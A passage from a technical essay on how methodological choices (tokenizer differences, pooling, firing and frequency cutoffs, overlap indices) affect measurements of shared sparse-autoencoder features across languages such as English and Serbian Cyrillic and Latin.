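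*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar behaviour over much longer distances. It measures how far a feature's signal stays above its usual level 1 to 512 tokens after the feature fires. In natural documents the signal was still clearly elevated at 512 tokens, but in shuffled documents it returned to about its usual level well before that. Persistence therefore depends partly on the order of the text, as expected if features follow a topic.

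When a feature's activations cluster, it has fewer independent chances to fire. In a simple model, a feature switches on or off in blocks of five tokens, with a 2% chance of being on in each block. The English sentence then has about 5 chances instead of 26, and the Serbian Cyrillic sentence has 9 instead of 45. The probability of firing at least once falls to 0.10 in English and 0.17 in Serbian Cyrillic, and the expected overlap between unrelated texts of those lengths falls from 0.32 to 0.07.

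Accidental overlap is much smaller in this version, but the Serbian set is now about 67% bigger than the English one, up from 46%.

The result changes if blocks follow the content instead of the tokens. A feature for a topic might stay on for the length of a phrase, which could take five tokens in English and nearly nine in Serbian Cyrillic. Both sentences would then have about five draws, and the extra tokens would have no effect. Measuring persistence in both words and tokens, in several languages, would show whether blocks follow content or tokens more closely. The answer might well differ between features for word pieces and features for topics.

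Features tend to stay active across more tokens in deeper layers, so a feature in an early layer probably has more independent chances to fire per sentence than one in a later layer. Accidental firing under the "anywhere" rule should therefore distort counts most in the early layers, where the model also reassembles split words.

### Why overlap rises with the length of the text

If features accumulate by chance, longer texts should overlap more. When Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee revisited Anthropic's earlier result that Claude shares features across English, French and Chinese, they found that the overlap between translations increases with sample length. They consider two explanations in a note that Anthropic published in September 2025.

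Much of the overlap between languages may have nothing to do with meaning. Some features might fire weakly because of uncertainty in the model or flaws in the dictionary, and others might track position in the text. More of these features would appear in both languages as the sample grew.

The other explanation is that the model needs context to work out what a text is about. As it processes more text, it builds a fuller representation, more of which is common to both languages. Jermyn and Gurnee think this almost certainly happens over the first few tokens, but it would have to continue for much longer to explain the trend. They favoured this explanation from the start because so many of the original findings had matched their intuitions about models and language.

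Comparing the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs can separate the effect of context from accidental firing. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so accidental firing should affect both equally. If context matters, active features should overlap more between languages in the last sentences. They did, and the differences were strongly skewed in that direction.

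As a control, Jermyn and Gurnee compared first sentences from unrelated English and French samples, and then last sentences. If the overlap came from accidental firing, it should again be the same in both comparisons. If it depended on growing context, the last sentences should overlap less, because by then the model represents the subject of each text more specifically. They found less overlap between the last sentences, and conclude that the model has a richer understanding later in the context.

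The control makes their case much stronger. If features for late positions in a text had caused the rise, unrelated last sentences should also have overlapped more, but they overlapped less.

The test shows that context has an effect, but not how much of the original trend it explains. Holding sentence length constant removes accidental accumulation from the comparison, so the test can't measure it. Both causes could contribute when the sample grows from a sentence to a paragraph. Plotting the overlap of unrelated paragraphs against their length would check this directly, since accidental accumulation would push the curve up and growing context would push it down.

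"Richer understanding" may also be too generous a description, because features that start firing early in a paragraph can stay on. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Most of the strongest features switched at the boundaries, but some continued to fire in later, unrelated passages. The effect may be weaker in ordinary dictionaries, whose features are less smooth. Such carry-over would produce both of Jermyn and Gurnee's results, because features left over from earlier sentences match when the paragraphs are translations of each other and differ when the paragraphs are unrelated.

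The evidence is also preliminary. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. The follow-up test used only English and French, not a lower-resource language such as Serbian. If a model builds up context more slowly in Serbian, or needs several tokens to complete each word, Serbian might gain less from a long paragraph than French does. But if Serbian only needs more text to catch up, a short sample might exaggerate the gap between Serbian and French. Running the first-and-last-sentence test on Serbian would be an easy way to find out.

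Researchers shouldn't compare overlaps from texts of very different lengths. Anthropic's paragraphs had more context and more tokens on which a feature could fire than Karne's single sentences. Both differences probably raise the overlap.

### Combining tokens before or after the dictionary

Pooling is any method that turns the values at many tokens into one value. Karne compared last-token, mean and maximum pooling on Gemma-3-27B. With maximum pooling, overlap was close to 1.0. Mean pooling preserved the order of the comparisons but was erratic across layers. Only last-token pooling cleanly separated translations and paraphrases from their baselines.

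An earlier version of the paper gives some averages. The overlap between an English sentence and its English paraphrase was 0.63 with the last token and 0.79 with the mean. For an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, the figures were 0.34 and 0.46. The maximum gave more than 0.94 in every comparison. (The later version puts the last-token figure for English and Russian at 0.39, so these values are approximate.)

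The "anywhere" rule is a kind of maximum, which would make it useless only if Karne had taken the maximum of the feature activations. The alternative is to combine the model's internal states first and pass the result through the dictionary once.

Karne doesn't say outright whether the experiment combined internal states or feature activations, but the results strongly suggest internal states. With Karne's cutoff of zero, the mean and maximum of the feature activations would select exactly the same features, yet the two methods gave very different overlaps. Unless the cutoff changed for this experiment, at least one of them must have combined internal states, and presumably both did. This would also be consistent with the last-token method, which encodes a single internal state.

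Combining internal states first makes the mean much stricter. A feature's score on the average state $\bar{x}$ is the average of its scores at the individual tokens:

$$w_i \cdot \bar{x} + b_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \left(w_i \cdot x_t + b_i\right)$$

This average must exceed the feature's threshold, which has a median of 339 at layer 31. To reach that median, a feature that scores zero on all but one token would need a score of about 8,800 on that token in a 26-token sentence, and about 15,300 in a 45-token one. In Karne's data, 95% of the activations at this layer were below 1,832, so almost no feature that fires only once could pass the threshold. The features that remain have high scores throughout the sentence and are probably more generic, which may be why the overlaps rose.

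The maximum fails for a different reason. An internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, and an element-wise maximum keeps each number's highest value across the tokens. The combined state never occurred at any token. Nearly all its numbers are unusually high whatever the text, so the dictionary may respond more to those high values than to the content.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, provides direct evidence that the order of pooling and feature extraction matters. It applies the same small network either before or after pooling. When raw internal states were pooled first, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings. When the network first extracted features at each token, the maximum did best in all twelve. In one setting, its AUC (a measure of how well a detector separates two classes, where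 1 is perfect) rose from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's barely changed. The features came from a network trained for the task, not from a sparse dictionary, but the reason for the improvement should carry over, since taking a maximum makes more sense when each number represents a feature.

Karne's comparison is therefore a good argument against pooling internal states when using an ordinary dictionary. It doesn't test the "anywhere" rule that Anthropic used, but someone could test that rule on Karne's 3,600 texts by encoding every token and then taking each feature's maximum activation in each text.

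Another option is to train the dictionary on pooled states, so that its training data matches the states it is later applied to. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the internal states over a chunk of text and trains the dictionary to reconstruct that average. Each chunk has a single active set, however many tokens it contains, so features no longer get extra chances to fire in languages that are split into more tokens. But a concept that appears at only one token still makes up a smaller share of the average in those languages, so the dictionary could miss brief mentions more often in Serbian than in English.

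### What the last token leaves out

The main argument for using the last token is that only it can draw on the whole text, as *Follow the Features* (2026) notes. Direct evidence that it works better is fairly limited. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study based on 30 sentences and their variants, Karne reports that the last token gave more robust results than the mean but gives no figures. *Follow the Features* uses sparse features to choose training examples for a language model, and its combined score was 4.18% with the last token and 3.68% with the mean. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which looked for environmental, social and governance content, the last token did best on the environmental task and the maximum did best on the social and governance tasks.

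The last token's state can draw on the whole sentence, but it doesn't necessarily contain all of it. The model computes that state to predict what comes next, and details from early in the sentence may no longer matter for that. A feature for photographers could fire on the word "photographer" and be silent twenty words later. The last-token rule would then leave it out of the active set in every language, even if it were perfectly shared.

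Word order can also affect which features are active at the end of a sentence. Karne's sentence about Timbuktu ends in English with "it has an airport", so the word that triggers the airport feature comes last. In a language that puts the word earlier, the feature may have switched off by the end, which would look like a failure to recognise airports. Word order could account for some of the difference between English and Serbian, but it can't explain this particular miss, because the feature fired on the Serbian Latin version and not on the Cyrillic one, which has the same words in the same order.

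Unlike the "anywhere" rule, the last-token rule can also miss a feature because of a brief gap in its firing. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* points out that a barely active feature can fall below the cutoff for one token and return at the next. For a typical feature, 5–11% of episodes ended in a gap of exactly one token before the feature fired again. The last token has to land on such a gap for the rule to miss the feature, so gaps probably explain only a small share of misses. They may be more common in lower-resource languages, though, if features there fire closer to their cutoffs.

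Overlap measured with the last-token rule needs a baseline too. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, which used wider dictionaries and five model sizes, Karne found an average overlap of 0.19 between unrelated English and Serbian sentences, and 0.28 between unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Each set of active features came from a single token, so extra chances to fire can't explain the difference. Features tied to the language probably explain it, along with features for the ends of sentences.

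One possible compromise is to encode only the last piece of each word, by which point the model has seen the whole word, and count a feature if it fires on any of those pieces. Karne's English and Serbian sentences have almost the same number of words, so features would have almost equal chances of firing in both. At $p = 0.02$, the chance of firing at least once would be 0.35 in English and 0.33 in Serbian, instead of 0.41 and 0.60. Features would also get a chance to fire near the word that concerns them. However, the rule needs a definition of a word, which is harder to give for languages written without spaces, such as Thai and Chinese. It would also give features fewer chances to fire in languages that need fewer words, such as Zulu.

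### Equal content or equal numbers of tokens

Giving every language the same number of tokens also removes the extra chances. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse and colleagues did this with 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens each, balanced across languages. They counted a feature as active in a sequence if it fired on at least one token.

Windows with the same number of tokens hold different amounts of text in different languages, which is a bigger problem for Serbian under Gemma's tokenizer than for Arabic under theirs. At Gemma's rates for Karne's sentences, 16 tokens hold about 13 English words but only 7 Serbian Cyrillic words. That is about 61% of an average English sentence and 36% of its Serbian Cyrillic version. A feature that fires on 4% of words in both languages would appear in about 41% of the English windows and 25% of the Serbian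 ones. It would look less active in Serbian only because the Serbian windows contain less text.

Equal windows therefore correct the bias for features that respond to tokens and create one for features that respond to words.

| Design | Feature that fires on 2% of tokens | Feature that fires on 4% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence: 26 English tokens, 45 Serbian Cyrillic tokens | 0.41 in English, 0.60 in Serbian | 0.58 in English, 0.56 in Serbian |
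| Same window: 16 tokens in each language | 0.28 in English, 0.28 in Serbian | 0.41 in English, 0.25 in Serbian |

Researchers who want to know whether languages share concepts usually care more about the kind of features in the last column, so equal content is the better design for them. Fixed windows also give the model less context in Serbian, where the window holds seven words, than in English, where it holds thirteen. If Jermyn and Gurnee are right about context, this should make the Serbian representation less complete.

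The windows probably distort Harrasse and colleagues' own results only slightly. They score each feature from 0 to 1 by how evenly its active sequences are distributed across the five languages. A feature that appeared in 41% of the sequences in each of four languages and 25% in the fifth would still score about 0.99. Their tokenizer also treats the languages more equally than Gemma's. The same windows would distort the results more in a study that counted a feature as belonging to a language only if it appeared in, say, at least 30% of that language's sequences.

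Translations make it easy to match content across languages, but large collections of text in different languages are rarely translations of each other. For these, a researcher could scale the token windows so that each holds about the same amount of content. At the average lengths of Karne's sentences, 16 English tokens carry about as much content as 27 Serbian Cyrillic tokens. The longer window again gives features that respond to tokens more chances to fire, so scaling would work best with a rule that counts activations only on the last token of each word.

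## Frequency cutoffs over a corpus: when a feature counts as belonging to a language

Instead of comparing one sentence with its translation, some researchers ask which language a feature belongs to, if any. They run a large sample of text in each language through the model and record how often the feature fires. A firing cutoff sets how strongly a feature must fire at one token. A frequency cutoff sets how often it must fire across a language's text. Most rules start from the firing rate per token:

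$$p_i^k = \frac{\text{tokens in language } k \text{ at which feature } i \text{ fires}}{\text{all tokens in language } k}$$

Every activation that passes the firing cutoff adds one to the count, however weak it is, and this can cause problems. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, some features with small activations hardly affected how well the transcoder rebuilt the model's output but had a large effect on the score for how multilingual the layer was.

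### Common tokens and high firing rates

Roughly one in twenty words of ordinary English is *the*. Gemma averages 1.24 tokens per English word, so a feature that fires only on *the* fires on about 4% of tokens. A feature for airports might fire on one token in 10,000 of general text. A cutoff of a few percent would keep the feature for *the* but discard the airport feature, even if the model uses it in every language.

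Features with high rates therefore tend to respond to function words, punctuation, common word endings or the language as a whole. Andrylie and colleagues examined which features fired on an English sentence in Llama 3.2 1B. In layers 0 to 2, the English-specific features fired mostly on commas and on words such as *has*, *the* and *of*. Some in layer 15 fired on almost the entire sentence.

Grammar alone can make such features look specific to one language. Russian and Serbian have no articles, so a feature for *the* has nothing to respond to in either language.

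Frequent features can also dominate an average that includes rare ones. To score a layer, Harrasse and colleagues multiply each feature's multilingual score by its firing rate, so a feature that fires on 20% of tokens has as much weight as 200 features that each fire on 0.1%. The layer scores rise in the middle layers and fall in the last ones, where the researchers also found a few features that fire on 50–100% of a language's tokens. Those features could account for much of the fall, even if features for particular concepts stayed as multilingual as before.

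### SAE-LAPE and the neuron cutoff it replaced

The method that Andrylie and colleagues call SAE-LAPE adapts one that Tang and colleagues published in 2024 for single neurons. It takes a feature's firing rates in 15 languages, divides each by their sum to get shares $q_i^k$, and computes the entropy of the shares:

$$H_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \ln q_i^k$$

The entropy is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and $\ln 15$ (about 2.71) if it fires at the same rate in all 15.

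Dividing by the sum removes information about how often the feature fires overall. A feature that fires on only one Korean token has an entropy of 0, the same as one that fires throughout Korean text and in no other language, so the method also needs a minimum rate. Tang and colleagues used the 95th percentile of all the rates they measured, which was 0.505 in Llama 2 70B, so a neuron had to fire on about half of a language's tokens.

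Andrylie and colleagues calculated the same percentile for sparse features and got 0.0007. Their samples had about 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language, so a feature could pass by firing on about 28 tokens in the smallest sample or 84 in the largest. A feature that fires only on one name might pass if that name recurs in a few texts.

The figure is low because TopK limits the average firing rate. At most 32 of 131,072 features can be active at each token, so the average can't exceed about 0.00024, and even a high-ranking feature fires rarely.

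Andrylie and colleagues replaced the percentile with two fixed requirements. In at least one language, a feature must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. It then counts as present in every language where its rate is at least half its highest rate. If only one language qualifies, the feature counts as language-specific. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 were specific to one language and 503 were shared by two or more.

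A 10% cutoff is over 400 times the average firing rate. With 32 active features per token, at most 320 features in a layer can reach the cutoff in any one language. SAE-LAPE therefore finds the most frequent features, and its count of 503 shared features is not an estimate of how many concepts the languages share.

The team could identify the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task, by counting which features fired. But some of the features' labels are misleading. One Korean-specific feature has a label about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, yet to pass the filters it had to fire in at least 98% of the Korean examples, most of which can't have been about him. The labels come from the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, while a frequency rule counts only how often it fires. One feature classed as Turkish-specific fires more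 strongly on verb endings in Romance languages such as Spanish than on Turkish.

"Specific" is also a generous word for what the half-of-maximum rule selects. A feature that fired on 20% of Thai tokens and 9% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would count as specific to Thai, provided that it appeared in enough Thai examples. Its entropy would be 99% of the maximum. (The published selection steps include no cutoff for the entropy itself.)

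Requiring a feature to fire in 98% of examples makes it easier for features to qualify in languages that need more tokens per sentence. If a feature fires independently at each token, it must fire on 14% of tokens to appear in 98% of 26-token sentences, but on only 8.3% to appear in 98% of 45-token sentences. With the 10% minimum rate, the effective cutoff would be 14% for English, at 26 tokens per sentence, and 10% for Serbian Cyrillic, at 45.

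English and other well-resourced languages also had fewer language-specific features than the rest, but this may not reflect the model itself. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the text used to train the dictionary, which was 74% English and otherwise German, French, Spanish and Italian. A dictionary trained on a great deal of English can learn many narrow English features, each too rare to reach the 10% cutoff. From occasional scraps of Thai, it might learn little more than a feature for Thai text in general, which would easily pass the cutoff. A lower-resource language could then look less shared because the dictionary's features for it are less detailed.

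### One firing per sentence under five rules

Suppose a feature fires once per sentence in both English and Serbian Cyrillic, as a feature for the final full stop might. If a sentence has 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian, the feature fires on 3.8% of English tokens and 2.2% of Serbian tokens. A cutoff of 3% within each language would keep the feature for English and drop it for Serbian.

Entropy is less sensitive to the difference. For two languages with equal rates, it is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If one language needs exactly twice as many tokens, its rate halves and the shares become 2/3 and 1/3:

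$$H = -\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2 \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}$$

At 26 and 45 tokens, the entropy is 0.948 bits. For a feature that fires equally often per sentence, these drops are small, but they grow with the gap in token counts. At 7.36 times as many tokens, the ratio for Amharic words under GPT-5's tokenizer, the entropy would be only 0.53 bits.

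The results of a relative rule depend heavily on the ratio it requires. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* builds on SAE-LAPE but uses a ratio of 0.8. If this is read as a share of the feature's highest rate, it is much stricter than 0.5. In the example, the Serbian Cyrillic rate is 58% of the English rate, so the feature counts as shared at 0.5 but English-only at 0.8. At Gemma's token counts, a ratio of 0.8 would also exclude Russian (73%) and Serbian in Latin script (67%).

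Counting texts instead of tokens avoids this problem. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied a search system that prefers documents in the language of the query. Their dictionary receives one averaged vector per text, so a feature fires at most once per text, however many tokens the text has. They call a feature frequent in a language if it fires on at least 99.9% of that language's texts, and unique to a language if it is frequent only in that language.

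For Chinese queries, an average of 17 of the top 20 results were irrelevant documents in Chinese. After the team removed the unique features and those frequent in several languages, the average fell to 5.3. This is good evidence that features selected this way carry language identity, although it doesn't show how much each group contributed. The cutoff is absolute, so a feature that fires on 99.9% of Chinese texts and 99.8% of Japanese ones counts as unique to Chinese.

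The table shows five rules applied to the once-per-sentence feature. The fourth row gives each language's share of the 16-token windows in which the feature fires, assuming the two languages have the same number of windows in total.

| Requirement | English | Serbian Cyrillic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3% of the language's tokens | 3.8% | 2.2% | English only |
| At least 50% of the highest rate | 100% | 58% | Shared |
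| At least 80% of the highest rate | 100% | 58% | English only |
| At least half of the windows in which it fires | 63% | 37% | English only |
| At least 99.9% of the language's sentences | 100% | 100% | Shared |

Three of the five rules assign the feature to English, although it behaves identically in both languages. Their errors favour the language with fewer tokens, usually the one with more training text.

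With translated text, researchers can correct for this by multiplying each firing rate by the average number of tokens per sentence in that language. This converts 3.8% and 2.2% back to one firing per sentence in each language. But it would distort the result for a feature that fires on every token, turning a rate of 100% in both languages into 26 firings per English sentence and 45 per Serbian sentence. Features that mark a language or script often fire this way, so the per-token rate suits them better. Researchers could compute both rates and count a feature as language-specific only if it qualifies under each, but this would exclude some borderline features and requires parallel text.

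### The 3% rule and its puzzling overlaps

Harrasse and colleagues count a feature as specific to a language if it fires on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences in which it fires are in that language. In their appendix, they define the 3% as a share of all tokens together, not of one language's tokens.

When languages are pooled, whether a feature passes the cutoff depends on how much of each language the sample contains. In the example above, the feature passes if the sample has equal numbers of English and Serbian tokens, because the pooled rate is 3.03%, but fails if it has equal numbers of sentences, because the rate drops to 2.82%.

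The composition matters even more in the experiment. On text with the proportions of the 90% English mixture, a feature that fired on every French token and no others would have a pooled rate of 2.5% and fail the test.

The appendix bases the rates on "the training data", which could mean either the model's unequal mixture or the equal samples the team used to train its transcoders. Equal samples seem more likely, because the paper reports overlaps for every pair of languages at 90% English, where the unequal mixture would leave few French or Arabic features to compare. But the rule is demanding if each language supplies a fifth of the tokens, since a feature that fires only in French must then fire on 15% of French tokens to reach 3% overall.

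The overlaps are harder to explain. As the training data became more English, the share of each non-English language's specific features that were also specific to English rose from 77% to 84%. When the data was 20% English, the non-English languages shared even more with one another, an average of 89%.

Under the stated rule, these figures should be close to zero. Each sequence is in one language, so a feature's shares across the five languages add up to 100%. A feature can be specific to both French and German only if exactly half of its sequences are in French and the other half are in German.

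Even many exact ties couldn't produce the published results. In the model with 90% English, every pairwise overlap is above 78%. If more than 78% of the French features are also German and more than 78% are also Arabic, then at least 56% must belong to all three languages. Those features would need half their sequences in each language, which adds up to 150%.

The calculation must therefore have differed from the description. The team may have measured the share of a language's sequences in which the feature fires, instead of the share of the feature's sequences that are in the language. Several languages can pass that test at once. This measure would also fit the 3% cutoff fairly well, because a feature that fires on 4.2% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, appears in about half of all 16-token sequences. The overlaps would then describe frequent features in general, including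 those for punctuation.

That explanation has a problem too. Another plot in the same appendix shows the features that fire on more than 5% of tokens in the model with 20% English. Harrasse and colleagues conclude from it that most of these features are language features. If most frequent features concentrate in one language, the sets of frequent features shouldn't overlap by 77–89%.

The language pairs also rank in an unexpected order. With 90% English, Chinese and Arabic share 86.6% of their features, while French and German, which have an alphabet and much vocabulary in common, share 78.1%. Andrylie and colleagues found a more intuitive pattern among their 503 shared features. Jaccard indices were high within the Romance languages and between Russian and Bulgarian, and German was the closest match to English.

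Until the team clarifies the calculation, the rise from 77% to 84% is weak evidence that English-heavy training draws other languages towards English. The unclear calculation doesn't affect the finding that the middle layers are the most multilingual, because that finding comes from a separate entropy score.

### Romanized text and the two Serbian scripts

Frequency rules also explain an apparent disagreement about whether features depend on script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues took sentences from FLORES+, which Karne later used for Serbian, and converted those in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters with a standard transliteration tool. Where possible they made two romanized versions, one with accents and other marks and one without. They selected the language-associated features for each version separately and compared the sets.

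The Jaccard index between the feature sets for native and romanized text was typically below 0.3. Romanized text also had almost no overlap with English, so the model wasn't simply processing it as English. Even the two romanized versions of Hindi, which differ only in their marks, had largely separate feature sets. Verma and colleagues conclude that these features encode a language's written form more than its abstract identity.

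Karne's overlap of 0.73 between the Cyrillic and Latin versions of the same Serbian sentence seems to contradict this. In the earlier study of five Gemma models, Karne found a lower average of 0.58, but the figure rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest to 0.65 in the largest. Over the same range, the overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The larger models therefore distinguished more clearly between sentences that share a meaning and sentences that share only a language.

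Both results can be true of the same model because they come from counts of different features. Karne counts every feature active at the end of a sentence, including features that fire in many languages. Verma and colleagues first select features that are concentrated in particular languages, which removes most of the features that could represent a concept shared by all languages.

Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 22 features in each script. Nineteen are the same in both, and the other three in each set mark the script. Karne's index would be 19/25, or 0.76. If the selection kept only the features that mark a script, the index would be 0, even though the model's features would be the same.

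Verma and colleagues provide further evidence that their rule selects features tied to the written form of the text. When they shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the selection, the overlap with the original set often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai. Shuffling destroys most of a sentence's meaning but keeps its words and their frequencies, while romanization preserves the meaning and changes how the words are written. The high overlap after shuffling also shows that the low overlap for romanized text isn't merely noise from selecting features twice.

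Karne's explanation is instead that romanized text is rare in training data, whereas Serbian speakers regularly use both scripts. A model trained on many Serbian texts in each alphabet has had a chance to connect them. It may have been trained on little Hindi in Latin letters, and even less in the exact spelling that a transliteration tool produces, since people who type Hindi this way generally use informal spellings without diacritics.

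Verma and colleagues argue against explanations based on scarce data. They found the same separation in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which understand romanized text better than the smaller models do. This makes it unlikely that the separation is just a failure to understand the text. It doesn't rule out Karne's explanation, though, because romanized text may be just as rare in the larger models' training data. Those models could have learned to understand it without developing the same frequent features for it as for the native script.

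The dictionaries could also exaggerate the separation. The one for Llama 3.2 1B, which Andrylie and colleagues also used, was trained almost entirely on text in five languages written in Latin letters. But the dictionary is at most part of the reason, because Verma and colleagues also found low overlap among the model's raw neurons, which don't depend on a dictionary. The neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, while the feature overlap stayed low throughout.

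The difference in counting rules is probably the larger cause of the disagreement, since it could produce both results without any difference between Hindi and Serbian. Rarity may well widen the gap. Exchanging the methods would separate the two explanations:

| Measurement | Prediction if the counting rule is the main cause | Prediction if rarity is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Features active at the last token, native and romanized Hindi | High overlap, as in Serbian | Low overlap |
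| Language-associated features, Serbian Cyrillic and Latin | Low overlap, as in Hindi | High overlap |

For the second row, the random baseline is higher between the two Serbian scripts (0.28) than between Serbian and English (0.19), which suggests that some features respond to Serbian in either alphabet. A frequency rule might select these features, which would keep the overlap for Serbian above zero. But the difference between the baselines is too small to suggest an overlap near 0.73.

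## Overlap indices and corrections for unequal active sets

After the tokenizer, firing cutoff and aggregation rule are fixed, the sets of active features in two languages often still differ in size. This difference alone limits the Jaccard index. If an English sentence activates 30 features and its translation activates 20, the index can be at most 20/30, or 0.67, which it reaches when all 20 are among the 30. For sets of sizes $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is the smaller, the maximum is $a/b$. A language in which fewer features pass the cutoff will therefore score lower even if English shares all of them.

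### How missed features lower the index

Suppose an English text activates $n$ features, and a share $m$ of them do not fire on the translation. If nothing fires in their place, the two sets have $(1-m)n$ features in common and $n$ in total, so

$$J = 1 - m$$

If a different feature fires in place of each missed one, the total rises to $(1+m)n$, and

$$J = \frac{1-m}{1+m}$$

| Share missed | Index with no replacement | Index if another feature replaces each miss |
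|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An index of 0.54 could mean that the translation did not activate 30% of the English text's features and activated as many others instead, or that it did not activate 46% and activated nothing new. The sizes of the active sets distinguish these cases, because the sets are equal in size in the first case, while in the second the translation's set is just over half the size of the English one.

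Overlap also depends on the type of cutoff. A TopK dictionary activates $k$ features at each token (provided that enough scores are positive), so another feature replaces each one it misses. A JumpReLU dictionary can miss a feature without activating another. The same 30% miss rate could give a Jaccard index of 0.54 with TopK and 0.70 with JumpReLU.

### One pair of texts, six results

This example shows how much the measured overlap depends on the method. The table lists the highest activation of each of six features on an English text and on its translation, before any cutoff. Each activation is divided by that feature's own threshold, so a feature at 1.0 only just counts as active in a JumpReLU dictionary.

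| Feature | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Concept 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Concept 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Concept 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Concept 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Word assembly | 0 | 1.5 |

All five concept features respond in both languages, but about 30% more weakly in the second. The sixth feature helps reassemble a word that the tokenizer has split, which isn't necessary in English.

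| Method | Active in English | Active in the other language | Shared | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cutoff of 1.0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Cutoff of 0.7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Four largest in each language | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Other language divided by 0.7, cutoff of 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Weighted index, no cutoff | – | – | – | 0.60 |

0.83 is the best measure of whether the same features respond at all, since five of the six do, but it is too high as a measure of whether they respond equally strongly.

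### Alternatives to the Jaccard index

The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared features by the size of the smaller set. At a cutoff of 1.0 it is 3/4, or 0.75, compared with a Jaccard index of 0.50. *Automated Protocoling for MRI Exams*, which compares sets of diagnoses and scanner settings, describes it as better suited to sets of different sizes. However, the coefficient is 1 whenever the larger set contains all of the smaller one. If a translation activated only three features, all of them for punctuation, and the English text activated the same three among its 30, the coefficient would be 1.

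It is safer to report the share of each set that the other recovers. In the example, the translation recovers 3/5 of the English features, and English recovers 3/4 of the translation's. With $x$ shared features, these two shares also determine the Jaccard index:

$$\frac{1}{J} = \frac{a}{x} + \frac{b}{x} - 1$$

Here $1/J$ = 5/3 + 4/3 − 1 = 2, so $J$ is 0.5. The two shares contain all the information in the index and also show which language has the unshared features.

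A weighted Jaccard index avoids a sharp cutoff by using the activations themselves. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the activations of feature $i$ on the two texts, it is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)}{\sum_i \max(u_i, v_i)}$$

In the example, the weighted index is 6.3/10.5, or 0.60. A feature whose activation slips from 1.01 to 0.99 hardly changes the index, but it would drop out of an ordinary active set. The weighted index doesn't correct for weak firing, however, because it falls when one language activates the same features less strongly. If only the five concept features existed, the index would be 6.3/9.0, or 0.70, which is the ratio of the two languages' activations.

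The calculation also needs activations from before the cutoff. A JumpReLU dictionary replaces the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 with zero, so using its output lowers the weighted index to 0.44, below the ordinary index. But scores from before the cutoff include a lot of noise. If 200 irrelevant features each scored 0.05 on one text and zero on the other, the denominator would nearly double and the index would fall to 0.31. Ignoring very small scores solves this problem but brings back a cutoff, although a less influential one.

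Ecologists have a similar problem when they ask whether two species tend to live on the same islands. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Jaccard index and two popular alternatives, including the overlap coefficient, depend on how common the species are. It proposes an index called alpha that does not. *CooccurrenceAffinity*, an article on software for calculating alpha, points out that a Jaccard index of 0.6 can indicate either a strong positive or strong negative association.

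An overlap index of 0.6 can be far above chance for small sets of features and the lowest possible value for large ones. In a dictionary with 100 features, two sets of 8 that share 6 have an index of 6/10, though by chance they would share fewer than one feature on average. Two sets of 80 that share 60 have an index of 60/100, but any two sets of that size must share at least 60.

Only a tiny share of a sparse dictionary's features are active at any one token, so sparse dictionaries are far from the second case. Applying the "anywhere" rule to a long text can move them closer to it.

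*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) develops a statistical test of whether an overlap exceeds chance. To use such a test on features shared across languages, the expected overlap has to come from real text. Karne's unrelated English and Russian sentences share about five features, compared with about 0.03 if every feature were equally likely to fire. The Forbes coefficient, which *Band-based similarity indices for gene expression classification and clustering* describes as the ratio of observed to expected matches, would be around 170 for these sentences, which have no meaning in common. A test that assumed equal chances would therefore find almost any two texts significantly similar.

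### What the corrections cost

Lowering the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.7 recovers both missed concepts in the example. The example is unrealistic, though, because no irrelevant feature scores between 0.7 and 1.0. Suppose the lower cutoff also let in three irrelevant features on each text. If the two texts had different ones, the index would be 5/12, or 0.42, lower than before the correction. If both texts had the same three, the index would be 8/9, or 0.89, and would overstate the sharing.

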